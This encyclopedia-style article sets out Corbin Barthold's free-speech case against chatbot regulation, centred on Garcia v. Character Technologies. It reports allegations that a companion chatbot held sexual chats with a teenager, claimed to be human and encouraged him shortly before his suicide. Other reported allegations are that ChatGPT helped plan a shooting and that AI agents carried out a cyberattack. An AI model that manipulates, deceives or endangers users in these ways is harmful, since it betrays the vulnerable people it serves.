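# Corbin Barthold's Free-Speech Case Against AI Regulation and Chatbot Liability

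## Barthold's career and the law behind the dispute

Corbin Barthold is an American appellate lawyer who argues that the First Amendment, which bars the government from abridging the freedom of speech, protects the output of AI chatbots. He bases this on the public's right to receive information and on AI companies' right to shape what their systems produce. In *AI + 1A*, his fullest statement of the case, Barthold (2026) adds that most current proposals to regulate chatbots would fail in court and that states have little room to regulate them.

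The dispute concerns large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems trained on vast amounts of text to produce text, and the chatbots that companies build on them. If a chatbot's replies count as protected speech, laws that restrict them and jury awards of damages for them may have to pass some of the strictest tests in American constitutional law. Otherwise, a state can regulate them about as freely as it regulates ordinary consumer products.

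### Career and employers

Barthold holds a law degree from the University of California, Berkeley. According to the Federalist Society, a network of conservative and libertarian lawyers at whose events he has spoken, he clerked for two federal trial judges, Steven Merryday in the Middle District of Florida and Robert Cleland in the Eastern District of Michigan. The Florida court later issued the ruling he attacks in the first lines of his paper. After clerking, he joined Browne George Ross, a Los Angeles litigation firm, as an associate and became a partner. He then moved to Washington Legal Foundation, a public-interest law firm in Washington, where he handled appeals on administrative law, the separation of powers, antitrust and technology.

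In September 2020, TechFreedom (2020) announced that Barthold was joining as internet policy counsel and director of appellate litigation. He said he was optimistic about technological change and "skeptical about anyone's ability to plan or manage that change". He added that courts have neither the authority nor the skill to make policy for fast-moving technologies, and he wanted judges to apply statutes as written. He distinguished statutory cases from those about constitutional free-speech rights, which he looked forward to defending.

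He also hosted TechFreedom's *Tech Policy Podcast*, which began in 2016 and had 439 episodes by 2026, on subjects ranging from spacesuits to pornography law. In early 2024 he spent an episode on the First Amendment problems of a House bill to ban TikTok. The show notes listed, in cruder language, the right to read whatever one likes as one of the topics. He was therefore discussing readers' free-speech rights, which he now relies on in his arguments about chatbots, before chatbots were the issue. The Supreme Court ruled against TikTok in 2025, a decision that Barthold calls an embarrassment.

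TechFreedom is a technology law and policy think tank that Berin Szóka founded in 2010. It describes itself as nonpartisan. InfluenceWatch's *TechFreedom*, an outside profile, calls it libertarian-leaning and lists Google and Facebook among its supporters.

Barthold was still at TechFreedom when his paper appeared in March 2026, but by July he had moved to NetChoice as senior litigation fellow. NetChoice said he would defend online speech, litigate complex appeals and make sure that the First Amendment "fully protects emerging technologies", including AI. NetChoice is a trade association of online businesses. Its members include Amazon, Google, Meta, Netflix, Pinterest and Snap, according to *NetChoice v Bonta SB 976 NDCal Round 1 Declaration Cleland Declaration*, a statement to a federal court in California by its general counsel, Bartlett Cleland (2026). The association sues states over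 internet laws and had 25 active cases when it promoted the founder of its litigation centre. It was also a party to *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court decision on social media moderation from which Barthold draws half of his theory. It also files briefs for companies, including one for the AI developer Anthropic in a suit by music publishers.

Barthold's current employer represents large technology companies. One of its members, Google, was a defendant in the lawsuit that started the dispute.

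### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI is an app for companion chatbots, which are made for personal or emotional conversation and often play a character. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, downloaded it in April 2023. The following account is his mother's, as Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida set it out in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025). Conway was ruling on a motion to dismiss, a stage at which a judge takes the plaintiff's allegations as true and asks whether they would add up to a legal claim. No court ever tested the allegations at trial.

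Setzer talked mostly with characters from *Game of Thrones*, and some of the conversations were sexual. Within a couple of months he could not stay away from the app. He withdrew to his room, quit the school basketball team and paid $9.99 a month for the premium version. His parents sent him to a therapist, who did not know about Character.AI and blamed social media. In February 2024 they took away his phone. He found it on 28 February and asked the chatbot that played Daenerys Targaryen what it would think if he came home right now. It replied, "please do my sweet king". He died by suicide shortly afterwards.

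In October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, where the founders had worked on an earlier chatbot model. She also sued Google's parent, Alphabet, but later dropped it from the case. Her claims included wrongful death, product liability, negligence, failure to warn, deceptive trade practices, unjust enrichment and intentional infliction of emotional distress. She objected both to what the characters wrote about sex and suicide and to how the company built the app. She alleged that the app did not confirm users' ages or give them a way to exclude indecent content, and that its characters imitated human habits such as stuttering and often insisted that they were real people.

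The defendants argued that the First Amendment barred all these claims because the chatbot's output was speech that users had a right to receive. They compared it to the dialogue of computer-controlled characters in video games and to conversation on social media, both of which the Supreme Court has protected. Garcia replied that the company could not assert its users' rights and that the output was not speech.

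Judge Conway signed her order on 20 May 2025, and the court filed it the next day. She ruled that Character Technologies could assert its users' First Amendment rights. Litigants ordinarily cannot assert the rights of other people, but courts have long let sellers assert their customers' rights. She cited a beer vendor who challenged a law against selling to young men, and a lecturer who defended the right of unmarried people to obtain contraceptives, and found the company in a similar position. She noted that the chatbot itself is not a person and has no rights under the Bill of Rights.

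The company still had to show that those rights were at stake, and the judge found that it had not. She wrote that the defendants "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech". They had to explain how a chatbot resembles a video game, not just say that it does, because games earned protection by communicating ideas. She also cited Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody*, in which Barrett asked whether a human being has made an expressive choice when an LLM does the deciding. The judge thought Character.AI's output was closer to that doubtful case. She concluded that the court was "not prepared" to hold that the output is speech "at this stage".

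The judge declined to rule in the company's favour on a thin argument early in the case. She did not hold that chatbot output lacks protection, and she could have reached a different view later. Some accounts blurred this distinction. The title of Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) goes well beyond the ruling, although the law firm's summary beneath it is accurate.

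Garcia mostly won on the remaining issues. The judge treated the app as a product only insofar as the claims arose from defects in the app, not from ideas or expressions within it. She let the claims against Google proceed on the theories that it had supplied a component and knowingly assisted. She dismissed the emotional distress claim, partly because the conduct was directed at the son and his mother was not present for it. Google's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company strongly disagreed and had not created, designed or managed the app (Payne, 2025, *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments*).

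Character Technologies asked for permission to appeal before trial. FIRE, a free-speech organisation, filed a brief in support, according to its *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* case page, arguing that the question was too important to leave with one trial court for years. The case then settled, as Barthold notes in his paper, and the appeals courts never answered the question. The order still stands as one trial judge's provisional view, which other judges may follow or ignore.

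Barthold thinks she went wrong "in the teeth of law and logic". He also writes that AI firms should take such deaths extremely seriously, and cautions that because many people use chatbots and some people take their own lives, the two will sometimes coincide by chance. That is a fair warning about statistics drawn from headlines, but it has less force against a complaint like Garcia's, which relied on particular messages sent moments before a death.

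### The steps a court takes

The First Amendment limits the government, but it came up in a mother's suit against a company because courts are part of the government. The Supreme Court held in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) that an award of damages for speech can violate the Constitution just as a statute can. In *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011), it threw out a verdict for a dead soldier's father against people who had picketed the funeral.

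An invented state statute makes the tests easier to follow. It bars companion chatbots from holding romantic conversations with users under 18, requires a state office to approve each new character before release, and orders the company to open every session with two messages. The first states that the user is talking to software, and the second warns that chatbots damage teenagers' mental health.

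A court first asks whether the law regulates speech. If chatbot output is not speech, the romance ban needs only a rational purpose, and nearly every law has one. Judge Conway did not go beyond this question, but Barthold would readily conclude that the output is speech. Even then, a few categories of speech get little or no protection, including obscenity, true threats, defamation, fraud and incitement to imminent lawless action. States may also keep some sexual material from minors that adults may see. Ordinary romantic talk does not fall into any of these categories.

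The approval requirement raises the problem of prior restraint, a government order that stops speech before it happens or makes the speaker get permission first. Courts presume such rules invalid. In *Thomas v. Collins* (1945), one of the cases Barthold relies on, the Supreme Court rejected a Texas law that made union organisers get a licence before soliciting members. A law that lets a state office hold back a fictional character until the office is satisfied would be very hard to defend in court. Damages for words already sent are not a prior restraint, though fear of them can deter a company from speaking just as much.

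Next the court asks whether the law is content-based, meaning that it treats speech differently according to its subject or message. The romance ban clearly is, because it still lets the chatbot discuss algebra with the same teenager. A two-hour daily limit on all chatbot use, whatever the topic, would look more neutral, and a court would then apply a less strict test, which requires the law to serve an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. If the limit covered only "companion" chatbots, the company would argue that the state had singled them out for what they talk about.

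A content-based law normally faces strict scrutiny, which means the state must prove that it has a compelling interest and that the law is the least restrictive means of serving it. Protecting children is a compelling interest in principle, but the Supreme Court can demand strong proof that a law is needed. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), it struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. The Court found that the state's studies showed at best a correlation with aggression, not a direct causal link to harm, and that a voluntary rating system already helped parents. Our invented state would need evidence that romantic chatbot conversations injure teenagers, and would have to explain why parental controls or alerts would not be enough.

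Courts do sometimes uphold laws about minors, however. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court applied a milder test than strict scrutiny to age checks on pornography sites and upheld them. Masnick and Gellis, who write for the technology blog Techdirt and sympathise with the challengers, reported in June 2026 that a federal appeals court had ruled for Ohio on its law restricting minors' use of social media. Barthold's prediction that bans on AI companions for minors will fail strict scrutiny therefore depends on courts applying that test.

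That leaves the two messages, which are compelled disclosures, or statements required by law. The First Amendment protects the choice to stay silent as well as the choice to speak. But under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a state may require a business to give "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what it sells if the requirement is reasonably related to a proper aim, such as preventing deception, and is not unduly burdensome. The notice that the user is talking to software probably qualifies. The mental health warning is much harder to justify under this test, because the company may dispute both the science and the state's wording.

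Social media companies are now challenging such warnings in court. Foster's *NetChoice Sues New York* (2026) announced a suit on 13 November against a state law that requires websites to post warnings in the state's own words. NetChoice has challenged similar laws in Minnesota and Colorado. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Throws Support Behind Colorado* (2026) describes a brief in which 18 attorneys general defend Colorado's notices as fact-based information about addictive products. The dispute is mostly about whether the warnings state facts or opinions. NetChoice's arguments in these lawsuits are not necessarily Barthold's.

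### Section 230

Besides their constitutional defenses, companies have Section 230, a 1996 federal law that protects online services from most liability for content that someone else provided. If a user posts a defamatory review, the person it defames can sue the user but generally not the website. The law also protects services that remove material in good faith. CCIA (2026), a technology trade group that filed a joint brief with NetChoice and the Electronic Frontier Foundation in July, argues that Congress saw such moderation as a way to make the internet safer. Plaintiffs have tried to avoid Section 230 by suing over the design of a service instead of its content. That approach was behind the Los Angeles social media verdict of March 2026, which Cedarbaum (2026) discusses in *Does Product Liability Offer a Route Around Section 230?* Section 230 played no part in Judge Conway's ruling,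 and whether it covers chatbots is uncertain because a chatbot's words come from the company's own model.

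## Why he says the First Amendment protects chatbot output

Barthold's paper makes two arguments, each intended to succeed without the other. One relies on the public's right to receive information, and the other on editorial control, the right to select and arrange material into an expressive product. He puts the public's right first because many of his readers distrust the AI companies. In *AI and the First Amendment*, a shorter version from April, Barthold (2026) tells those readers they can set corporate rights aside, since "Attacks on AI speech are attacks on *you*."

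By starting with the public, Barthold also avoids a dispute among his allies about who is speaking. *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (Salib 2024) surveys the possible speakers. Madeline Lamo and Ryan Calo treat a bot's output as its programmers' speech, and Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson think the same is often true of generative AI. Cass Sunstein credits the user who wrote the prompt. Toni Massaro and Helen Norton argue that existing law does not rule out rights for a sufficiently complex AI. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston who also advises the Center for AI Safety, disagrees with them all and thinks the output is nobody's protected speech. His article, which predates Barthold's argument, is the most thorough case against Barthold's position.

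### The right to receive information

Barthold cites eight Supreme Court decisions, from 1943 to 2017. His best is *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965). Corliss Lamont wanted to read an issue of *Peking Review*, a Chinese magazine, but a federal law let the Post Office withhold foreign communist propaganda until the addressee returned a card asking for it. The Court struck the law down because it burdened the addressee's own First Amendment rights. The ruling rested on the American reader's rights alone, since the publishers were foreigners abroad, who have no rights under the Constitution.

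In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), officers searched a suspected bookmaker's home and found three pornographic films. States may ban the sale of obscene material, but the Supreme Court overturned his conviction for possessing it and held that the Constitution protects a right to receive information and ideas. Barthold admits in a footnote that the opinion also relies on the privacy of the home, but adds that people use chatbots at home too.

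Barthold relies on *Smith v. California* (1959) to answer regulators who might argue that readers have a right only to whatever is available, so the state can leave users alone and order the company to build a chatbot that says less. Los Angeles had convicted a bookseller, Eleazar Smith, of possessing an obscene book, under an ordinance that did not require proof that he knew its contents. The Court reasoned that a bookseller who is liable for every book will stock only those he has inspected. Because he cannot inspect many, his customers lose access to lawful books as well as obscene ones. An AI company that must pay whenever a reply turns out badly has the same incentive. It will train its model to refuse whole subjects, and users will lose harmless answers.

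This explains well how liability can hurt readers, but it cannot establish that chatbot output is protected. In *Smith*, the Court was worried about lawful books. The state can cut off the supply of unprotected material, even to people who are entitled to possess it. In *United States v. Reidel* (1971), two years after *Stanley*, the Court let the government prosecute a man for selling obscene booklets by mail to adults. Liability is also still possible under *Smith*, because the Court objected to the ordinance for punishing booksellers who didn't know what was in the books. A law aimed at harms that a company knew about would be easier to defend.

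So Barthold needs the right to receive information to cover text that no person wrote, though people wrote or spoke the material in all eight of his cases. Kate Crawford, a communication professor at the University of Southern California, raises this problem in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Of Slop and Swarms*. She observes that a person may enjoy whale song or construction noise without having a constitutional right to hear it, and that one court has rejected a right to listen to captive macaques. She adds that readers can generally find the human writing from which a model derived its answer. She also cites *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), in which the Supreme Court refused to let people sue over the censorship of other speakers merely because they wanted to hear those speakers.

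Barthold concedes that human propagandists produced Lamont's magazine, and that the Court has sometimes described hearing as completing someone else's right to speak. But he cites other passages that treat information as valuable in itself. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), a case about pharmacy records, the Court called facts the starting point for much of the speech that matters most. He concludes that only the effect on the reader counts. Some of his supporting quotations are weaker than they look because they come from a dissent, a concurrence and a plurality opinion, none of which a majority of the Court joined.

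Barthold still has the better argument on the narrow question of whether machine text can qualify for protection at all. Unlike a macaque's call, a chatbot's answer can explain a tax bill, and a reader can believe it, check it or argue with it, as with an unsigned pamphlet. *Murthy* concerned who may sue, and a user whose chatbot a state has restricted has a far more specific complaint than the plaintiffs in that case. Sunstein (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*, likewise accepts that restrictions on AI might raise serious constitutional issues when they affect human readers and listeners. Some of the history also supports Barthold. In a 2026 Stanford Law School podcast episode, *The Declaration In the Age of General Purpose AI*, the legal scholar Tsesis argued that the First Amendment exists for human expression and self-government. Another speaker pointed out that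 abolitionists had also fought for the public's right to receive contested writing, including through the mail.

Barthold has a harder time showing that the right deserves strong protection. Salib agrees that people have an interest in reading AI output, but he thinks courts should protect it only lightly when the speaker has no rights. He relies mainly on *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972). American academics had invited a Belgian Marxist to speak, and the government refused him a visa under a statute that excluded advocates of world communism. The Court recognised the academics' interest in hearing him but ruled for the government, requiring little more than a "legitimate and bona fide" reason. Barthold leaves the case off his list and says it favors neither side.

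Sunstein reads *Kleindienst* as a decision about immigration. Salib answers with *Bridges v. Wixon* (1945), in which the government tried to deport a union organiser over communist literature. That was also an immigration case, but the organiser already lived in the United States and so had free-speech rights, and he won. Salib then cites a case unrelated to immigration, *Pell v. Procunier* (1974), in which the Court let California prisons refuse journalists' requests to interview particular inmates in person because the justification was "substantial". From these cases he derives the rule that a state may regulate AI output if its reason is legitimate and not a pretext.

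*Lamont* does not fit that rule. Salib explains it in a footnote as a case about forcing dissidents to identify themselves, but the Court described the injury as one to the addressee's First Amendment rights. Salib's two main cases also involve borders and prisons, where judges usually defer to officials. In both, the ideas could still get through, because Americans could read the Belgian's books and prisoners could write letters. A ban on a whole class of chatbot answers might leave no such route. The precedents therefore support a right to read machine text, but they do not show that every content-based limit on it must face strict scrutiny. Barthold's predictions about particular bills depend on that stronger claim.

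John Ehrett, a former chief counsel to Senator Josh Hawley, and Brad Littlejohn, of the conservative think tank American Compass, would rather change the precedents than apply them. In their essay "The Post-human First Amendment", which Littlejohn summarises in *The First Amendment as Suicide Pact*, they argue that people have a right to speak because speaking is part of human nature. They say judges forgot this over the past 75 years and extended protection to advertising and to conduct such as nude dancing, until the right could attach to anything that produces an imitation of speech.

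Barthold calls this "Jacobin zeal" from people who claim to be conservatives. If corporations lost their speech rights, he writes, the government could start pushing around Fox News and the *Wall Street Journal*'s opinion page. He adds that the Supreme Court recognised corporate speech long before *Citizens United*, the campaign-spending decision that the pair want it to reconsider. The two sides are closer on current law than their tone suggests, since Littlejohn himself expects that courts following recent precedent may well treat AI output as the companies' protected speech. The pair's theory ties the right to human nature, but it still has to account for the human reader. It helps least with whether people have a right to receive speech from bots, which the host of a podcast episode also called *The Post-Human First Amendment* discussed with both men.

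### Editorial control

Barthold bases the companies' own free-speech claim on two Supreme Court cases. In *Hurley v. Irish-American Gay, Lesbian and Bisexual Group of Boston* (1995), the Court held that the organisers of a St Patrick's Day parade could exclude an LGBT group, because a parade is the organisers' expression even when they admit nearly everyone else and never edit what the marchers say. *Moody v. NetChoice* concerned Florida and Texas laws that restricted how social media companies moderate posts. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined the full range of situations the laws covered. A majority also explained that a company engages in protected editorial activity when it curates a feed. Barthold acknowledges that the ruling did not depend on this explanation, but says the Court offered it specifically to guide the lower courts.

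He finds the same activity throughout the making of an LLM. The company picks the training data, and a model trained on slanted text will tend to give slanted answers. He notes that Chinese developers train on data that the Communist Party has vetted. The company then sets alignment objectives, which are the goals of a later round of training that uses ratings and written principles to teach the model what a good answer looks like. Finally, it adds guardrails so that the model refuses, for example, to help build an illegal weapon.

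His main example is Google's AI model Gemini, whose image generator produced Asian Vikings, Black Nazis and a multicultural set of Founding Fathers in early 2024. After a scandal, Google paused the feature and changed it. Barthold argues that people were angry because they saw opinions that Google controlled, and that nobody would have cared if the pictures had been mere machine noise. The episode shows that a company's general settings can give thousands of outputs what the public recognises as a viewpoint, but it shows less about any single picture. Google presumably never decided to depict a Black Nazi, and its retreat looks as much like fixing a malfunction as like an editor changing their mind.

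Salib builds his argument on that gap between the setting and the output. A video game designer has something to convey and works to make the game convey it, while LLM developers want a system that can discuss anything. GPT-4 could describe the mating habits of the western corn rootworm, a subject on which probably nobody at OpenAI had a view. If a model's answers favor Paul McCartney and its makers all prefer George Harrison, nothing has gone wrong. Salib compares alignment to raising a child. A mother teaches her daughter to be kind, and the girl announces that she loves Aunt Jennifer, whom the mother cannot stand. The mother's teaching influenced what the girl said, but the girl was not speaking for her mother. He allows that tuning a model might itself be expressive, and denies only that this makes the model's answers the company's speech.

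Branum (2026), in *If AI Outputs Aren't Speech, Who Has to Prove They're Human?*, describes other scholars who reach the same result by different arguments. Mackenzie Austin and Max Levy rely on the fact that no human knows what a model will say as it says it. David Atkinson, Jena Hwang and Jacob Morrison argue that models lack any intent to communicate.

Salib wrote before the Supreme Court decided *Moody*, and the decision weakens his argument here. Nobody at a social media company reads each post before the algorithm demotes it, yet the majority treated the resulting feed as the company's expression. General rules can therefore count as editing. But those rules sorted posts that people had already written, whereas a model composes new sentences. The majority also said in a footnote that it was not considering feeds that respond solely to what users do online, without applying the company's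 own content standards. A companion chatbot that follows its user's lead comes close to that description, although it normally has some guardrails.

Barthold's editorial argument is strongest when a law overrides a choice the company made, as it would if a state ordered a model to stop refusing racist jokes. The argument is much weaker for a reply that the developers never imagined or had tried to prevent, since a company can hardly defend a reply as its editorial judgment while telling the court that the reply broke its rules. Winning on this argument could also weaken a defense under Section 230. That law covers content from somebody else, so it becomes harder to invoke the more a chatbot's words count as the company's own expression.

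### The human expressive choice test

Justice Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody* is the main judicial obstacle to Barthold's argument. She contrasted two ways of using AI to moderate posts. In one, a platform's owners decide to remove posts that promote a certain candidate, and the software carries out their decision. In the other, they tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and leave an LLM to decide what counts as hateful. She doubted that any human had made an expressive choice in the second case. Judge Conway likened Character.AI's output to this second case.

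Barthold criticized Justice Barrett's *Moody* concurrence on 9 March 2026, shortly before his paper came out, in *Barrett's Moody Concurrence*, episode 431 of his podcast. The episode's subtitle calls the opinion "Oddly Popular, Wholly Wrong". His paper complains that Barrett was only asking questions, but that judges in *Garcia* and two social media cases have treated them as answers. *Making Sense of Justice Barrett's NetChoice Concurrence*, a post at The Volokh Conspiracy, is also critical, professing not to understand why she had raised such "random questions".

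Barthold first replies that the test rests on a misreading of *Hurley*. The parade organisers would have been protected even if they had let everyone march, he argues, so a company that lets its chatbot talk about anything should be protected too. He is right that *Hurley* does not require a single clear message. The case helps him less on whether a human must be involved, because people organised the parade and marched in it.

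Barthold also argues that there is no workable way to draw a line based on how much control a person has over the expression. Jackson Pollock did not know where each drop of paint would land, a librarian does not know every opinion on the shelves, and a photographer points the camera and lets the machine do the rest. An editor may run an article on a hunch, as a favour to a friend or on the toss of a coin, and Barthold thinks no judge should want to ask which. If a person made some choice anywhere in the process, he says, a court should ask only whether the end product is expressive.

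The examples do not quite match chatbot output. Pollock could look at the canvas before he showed it, and a photographer can throw away a bad print, but a chatbot's user sees the reply before anyone at the company does, if anyone there ever does. The Supreme Court drew a similar line for photography in an 1884 copyright case over a portrait of Oscar Wilde, finding that the photographer was the author because he had posed Wilde and chosen the costume. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Crawford would borrow the Copyright Office's modern version of this test, which depends on how much a human contributed and how predictably the output followed. A journalist who uses AI to tighten an article would pass, but a campaign worker who tells a swarm of agents to promote a candidate and leaves the rest to them would not.

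Barthold comes close to accepting such a line himself. Discussing Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, he supposes that agents could "at some point" act so far from human input that nobody's right of editorial control applies. He then relies on the public's right to read what the agents write. But if agents can act too far from a human choice, judges will have to decide when they have, which makes his claim that the question is unanswerable much weaker.

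Branum, of the Center for Democracy & Technology, makes a stronger case for the practical objection. Readers can seldom tell from a text who wrote it. OpenAI withdrew its own detector in 2023 for inaccuracy, and researchers have found that such tools disproportionately misclassify the writing of non-native English speakers. Credentials can prove that a real person holds an account, but not that the person wrote or endorsed a particular post. She fears that a rule protecting only human expression would push platforms to demand identification from everyone. This is a serious worry for laws that cover the whole internet, but it hardly applies to a case like *Garcia*, where everyone knew that a machine had produced the words. Branum agrees that courts can manage the question of authorship in an individual lawsuit.

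### Picturing an opponent in control

Barthold knows that judges and voters respond to more than precedent, so he asks each party to imagine the other in charge of AI. He asks conservatives to picture the diverse Vikings as a government mandate, or a model that refuses to list the great works of the Western canon. He asks liberals to picture Donald Trump deciding what chatbots may say about immigration raids, Gaza or slavery. He also cites a 2025 executive order against "woke AI" in the federal government. He thinks the order just might be constitutional because it covers only models the government itself uses, but he asks readers to imagine it applied to every model in the country.

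Barthold warns that without First Amendment protection "all bets are off", but this overstates what his opponents propose. Under Salib's lighter test, the state would still need a legitimate reason that was not a pretext, and an order to praise the president should fail. Yet the precedent behind that test, *Kleindienst*, gives Barthold some support. The Court upheld the use of a statute that singled out advocates of communism, so the test might not stop a determined government from targeting another political doctrine.

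### Rulings since *Garcia*

Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI Have Speech Rights?* reported in July 2026 that courts had given no definitive guidance on whether the First Amendment protects chatbot output. Lyons (2026), who shares Barthold's view that many chatbot outputs are protected, wrote in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* that the *Garcia* court had "punted".

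Later rulings bear on the question only indirectly. In July 2026 a court ordered Google to defend itself against a defamation suit by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck over false statements that he attributes to its AI, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) examines Starbuck's theory for proving actual malice, which means that a publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the risk that it was. That requirement comes from *New York Times v. Sullivan* and exists to protect speech. Debating whether Starbuck can meet it presupposes that the First Amendment applies to the AI's output. This gives Barthold's view some support, though it is not a holding.

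A federal court in San Jose disagreed on a related point in August, ruling that the First Amendment protects social media companies when they block speech but not when they recommend it, according to Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026). The article describes the decision as very bad. If judges applied that distinction to chatbots, the First Amendment would protect a company's refusals but might not protect its tailored replies.

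More decisions should follow. One tracker counts nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers, according to the Free Speech Center's *How Does the First Amendment Govern Liability for AI?* In one of them, a widow says ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the attack that killed her husband at Florida State University. She has told a federal court that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI from her suit, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

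## Lawsuits over chatbot harm and laws on what chatbots may say

Most people who sue a chatbot company claim that it sold a defective product or failed to take reasonable care, and would rather not argue about whether the chatbot's words are speech. Legislators have also begun writing rules specifically for chatbots, especially those that teenagers use. Barthold thinks that both the lawsuits and the rules are usually attempts to regulate speech under another name.

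### Defective products and duties of care

Product liability law makes manufacturers and sellers liable for harm caused by defective products. Barthold argues that books and films are products too, and that a dangerous message does not make them defective. "When a book binding explodes, call me," he writes. He contrasts a chatbot, which exists to talk, with his coffee maker, which displays the time only incidentally. He would let the state regulate an AI company's data practices, cybersecurity and energy use, but he regards any rule about what the chatbot says as a rule about speech.

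Courts have generally taken this view of books. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two mushroom hunters relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, ate what they picked and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court refused to apply product liability to the ideas in the book. But it said aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, were different because a pilot uses a chart as a tool, much like a compass. A chatbot that plays a character from *Game of Thrones* is closer to the book, but one that works out a drug dose has more in common with the chart than Barthold's comparison suggests.

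Some bills would instead impose a duty of care, which requires reasonable steps to avoid harming users. Barthold calls this "a duty to censor" when the product is speech. A Florida pastor, for example, blames ChatGPT's medical advice for his pulmonary embolism. The Free Speech Center shares Barthold's fear that broad liability for such advice would make developers restrict their models. But the law already imposes a duty of care on some speech. Since *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), states have been free to make newspapers pay damages for careless falsehoods about private individuals, and newspapers have continued to write about private individuals.

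Supporters of a duty of care do not trust chatbot companies to protect children on their own. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) calls for legal duties instead of voluntary commitments. The advocacy group cites claims that Character.AI contributed to several teenagers' suicides and encouraged others toward violence against their families.

### Suicide and causation

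Barthold also thinks *Garcia* was a bad case under ordinary tort law, the law of civil wrongs. By default, nobody is liable for another person's suicide unless they have a special relationship to that person, such as custody. In July 2025, according to a transcript of FIRE's *So to Speak* podcast, he said that the chatbot had told Sewell Setzer not to kill himself when the boy explicitly mentioned suicide, and that their last exchange, about coming home, was vague. He recalled that Katharine Hepburn's brother died by hanging just after the family saw a play that included a hanging. If such a slight trigger were enough, he argued, every bereaved parent would have to explain what they said the day before. He admitted that he once lost a debate in San Francisco when his opponent read the "come home" line aloud.

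But unlike a play, which is the same for everyone in the audience, Character.AI's chatbot was answering one boy who had already mentioned suicide to it. Judge Conway let the wrongful death and negligence claims proceed, so she evidently did not share Barthold's view that the suit was "a real loser as a matter of tort law". A jury might still have agreed with him about causation.

Barthold's one concession, in a footnote, is that some plaintiffs could perhaps get around the First Amendment by alleging that the chatbot "affirmatively facilitated" a suicide, though he wants the bar for proving it to be high. The Minnesota Supreme Court drew a similar line in 2014, in the case of William Melchert-Dinkel, who posed online as a suicidal nurse and urged people to hang themselves. The court struck down the state's ban on encouraging or advising suicide but upheld the ban on assisting one. Under that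 distinction, a company would face much greater legal risk if its chatbot explained how to tie the noose than if it wrote "please do my sweet king".

### Suing over the design

The plaintiffs answer that they object to how the company built the product, regardless of the ideas it expresses. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* explains that such a claim is attractive because it avoids both the First Amendment and Section 230 and holds the company to a manufacturer's standards. Barthold calls this a motte-and-bailey, a switch between a modest claim that is easy to defend and an ambitious one that is not. He argues that the lawyers say they are targeting the tools, but their complaints extend to a chatbot's "um" and "uh".

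He has a point about the stutter, which is part of how a character talks. Age checks are different, because a court can consider whether the company should have had them without reading any conversations. Much of what plaintiffs care about falls between these two cases. At a September 2026 panel for congressional staff, Barthold said that deciding how readily a model agrees with its user is "an expressive decision" (Congressional Internet Caucus Academy, 2026). Answering the same opening question, Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center said that some of what developers do is expressive but a lot of it is not. If Barthold is right about agreeableness, a company could claim constitutional protection for a model that flatters a delusional user, and little would remain of the design theory. In *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability*, Lyons (2026) offers a more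 workable test, which considers what a regulation is trying to do and how enforcing it would affect speech.

State governments are now plaintiffs as well. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over ChatGPT. Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, expects other plaintiffs to model their suits on the complaint, whether or not it succeeds. Eight more attorneys general sued in October, alleging that OpenAI had presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI says that its protections for young users lead the industry. The safety allegation is shrewd because it concerns OpenAI's own statements about its product, and the First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising. A court that accepted all of Barthold's theory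 could still hear that claim. California's November suit has less to do with chatbot speech, since it blames OpenAI for a cyberattack by its AI agents, according to the Los Angeles Times's *California sues OpenAI* (2026).

### Section 230

Barthold has said very little about whether Section 230 protects chatbots. His paper does not rely on the law. In the FIRE discussion of AI regulation and *Garcia*, the other two speakers praised Section 230, but he took no position on whether it covers a chatbot's answers.

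Section 230 treats anyone even partly responsible for creating or developing information as its provider, so the dispute is over whether a chatbot's maker helps to create its answers. Techdirt's *Yes, Section 230 Should Protect ChatGPT And Other Generative AI Tools* (2023) argued for protection, disagreeing with the policy scholar Matt Perault, who thinks ChatGPT co-creates what it writes. The case for protection is strongest when a model summarises a website much as a search engine would quote it, and weakest when the model makes up a crime and attributes it to a real person, since no website provided that claim.

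Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who drafted Section 230, doubt that it covers generative AI, according to Lawfare's *Cox and Wyden on Section 230 and Generative AI*. Their opinion does not bind courts, but it is awkward for the companies. The defense also lost some of its value in August 2026, when a federal appeals court held that Section 230 protects a company from liability but not from being sued, according to Mike Masnick, who criticized the ruling on Techdirt's *section 230* page. Many of the chatbot suits do not depend on the statute anyway, according to Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026).

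### Teenagers' rights and the GUARD Act

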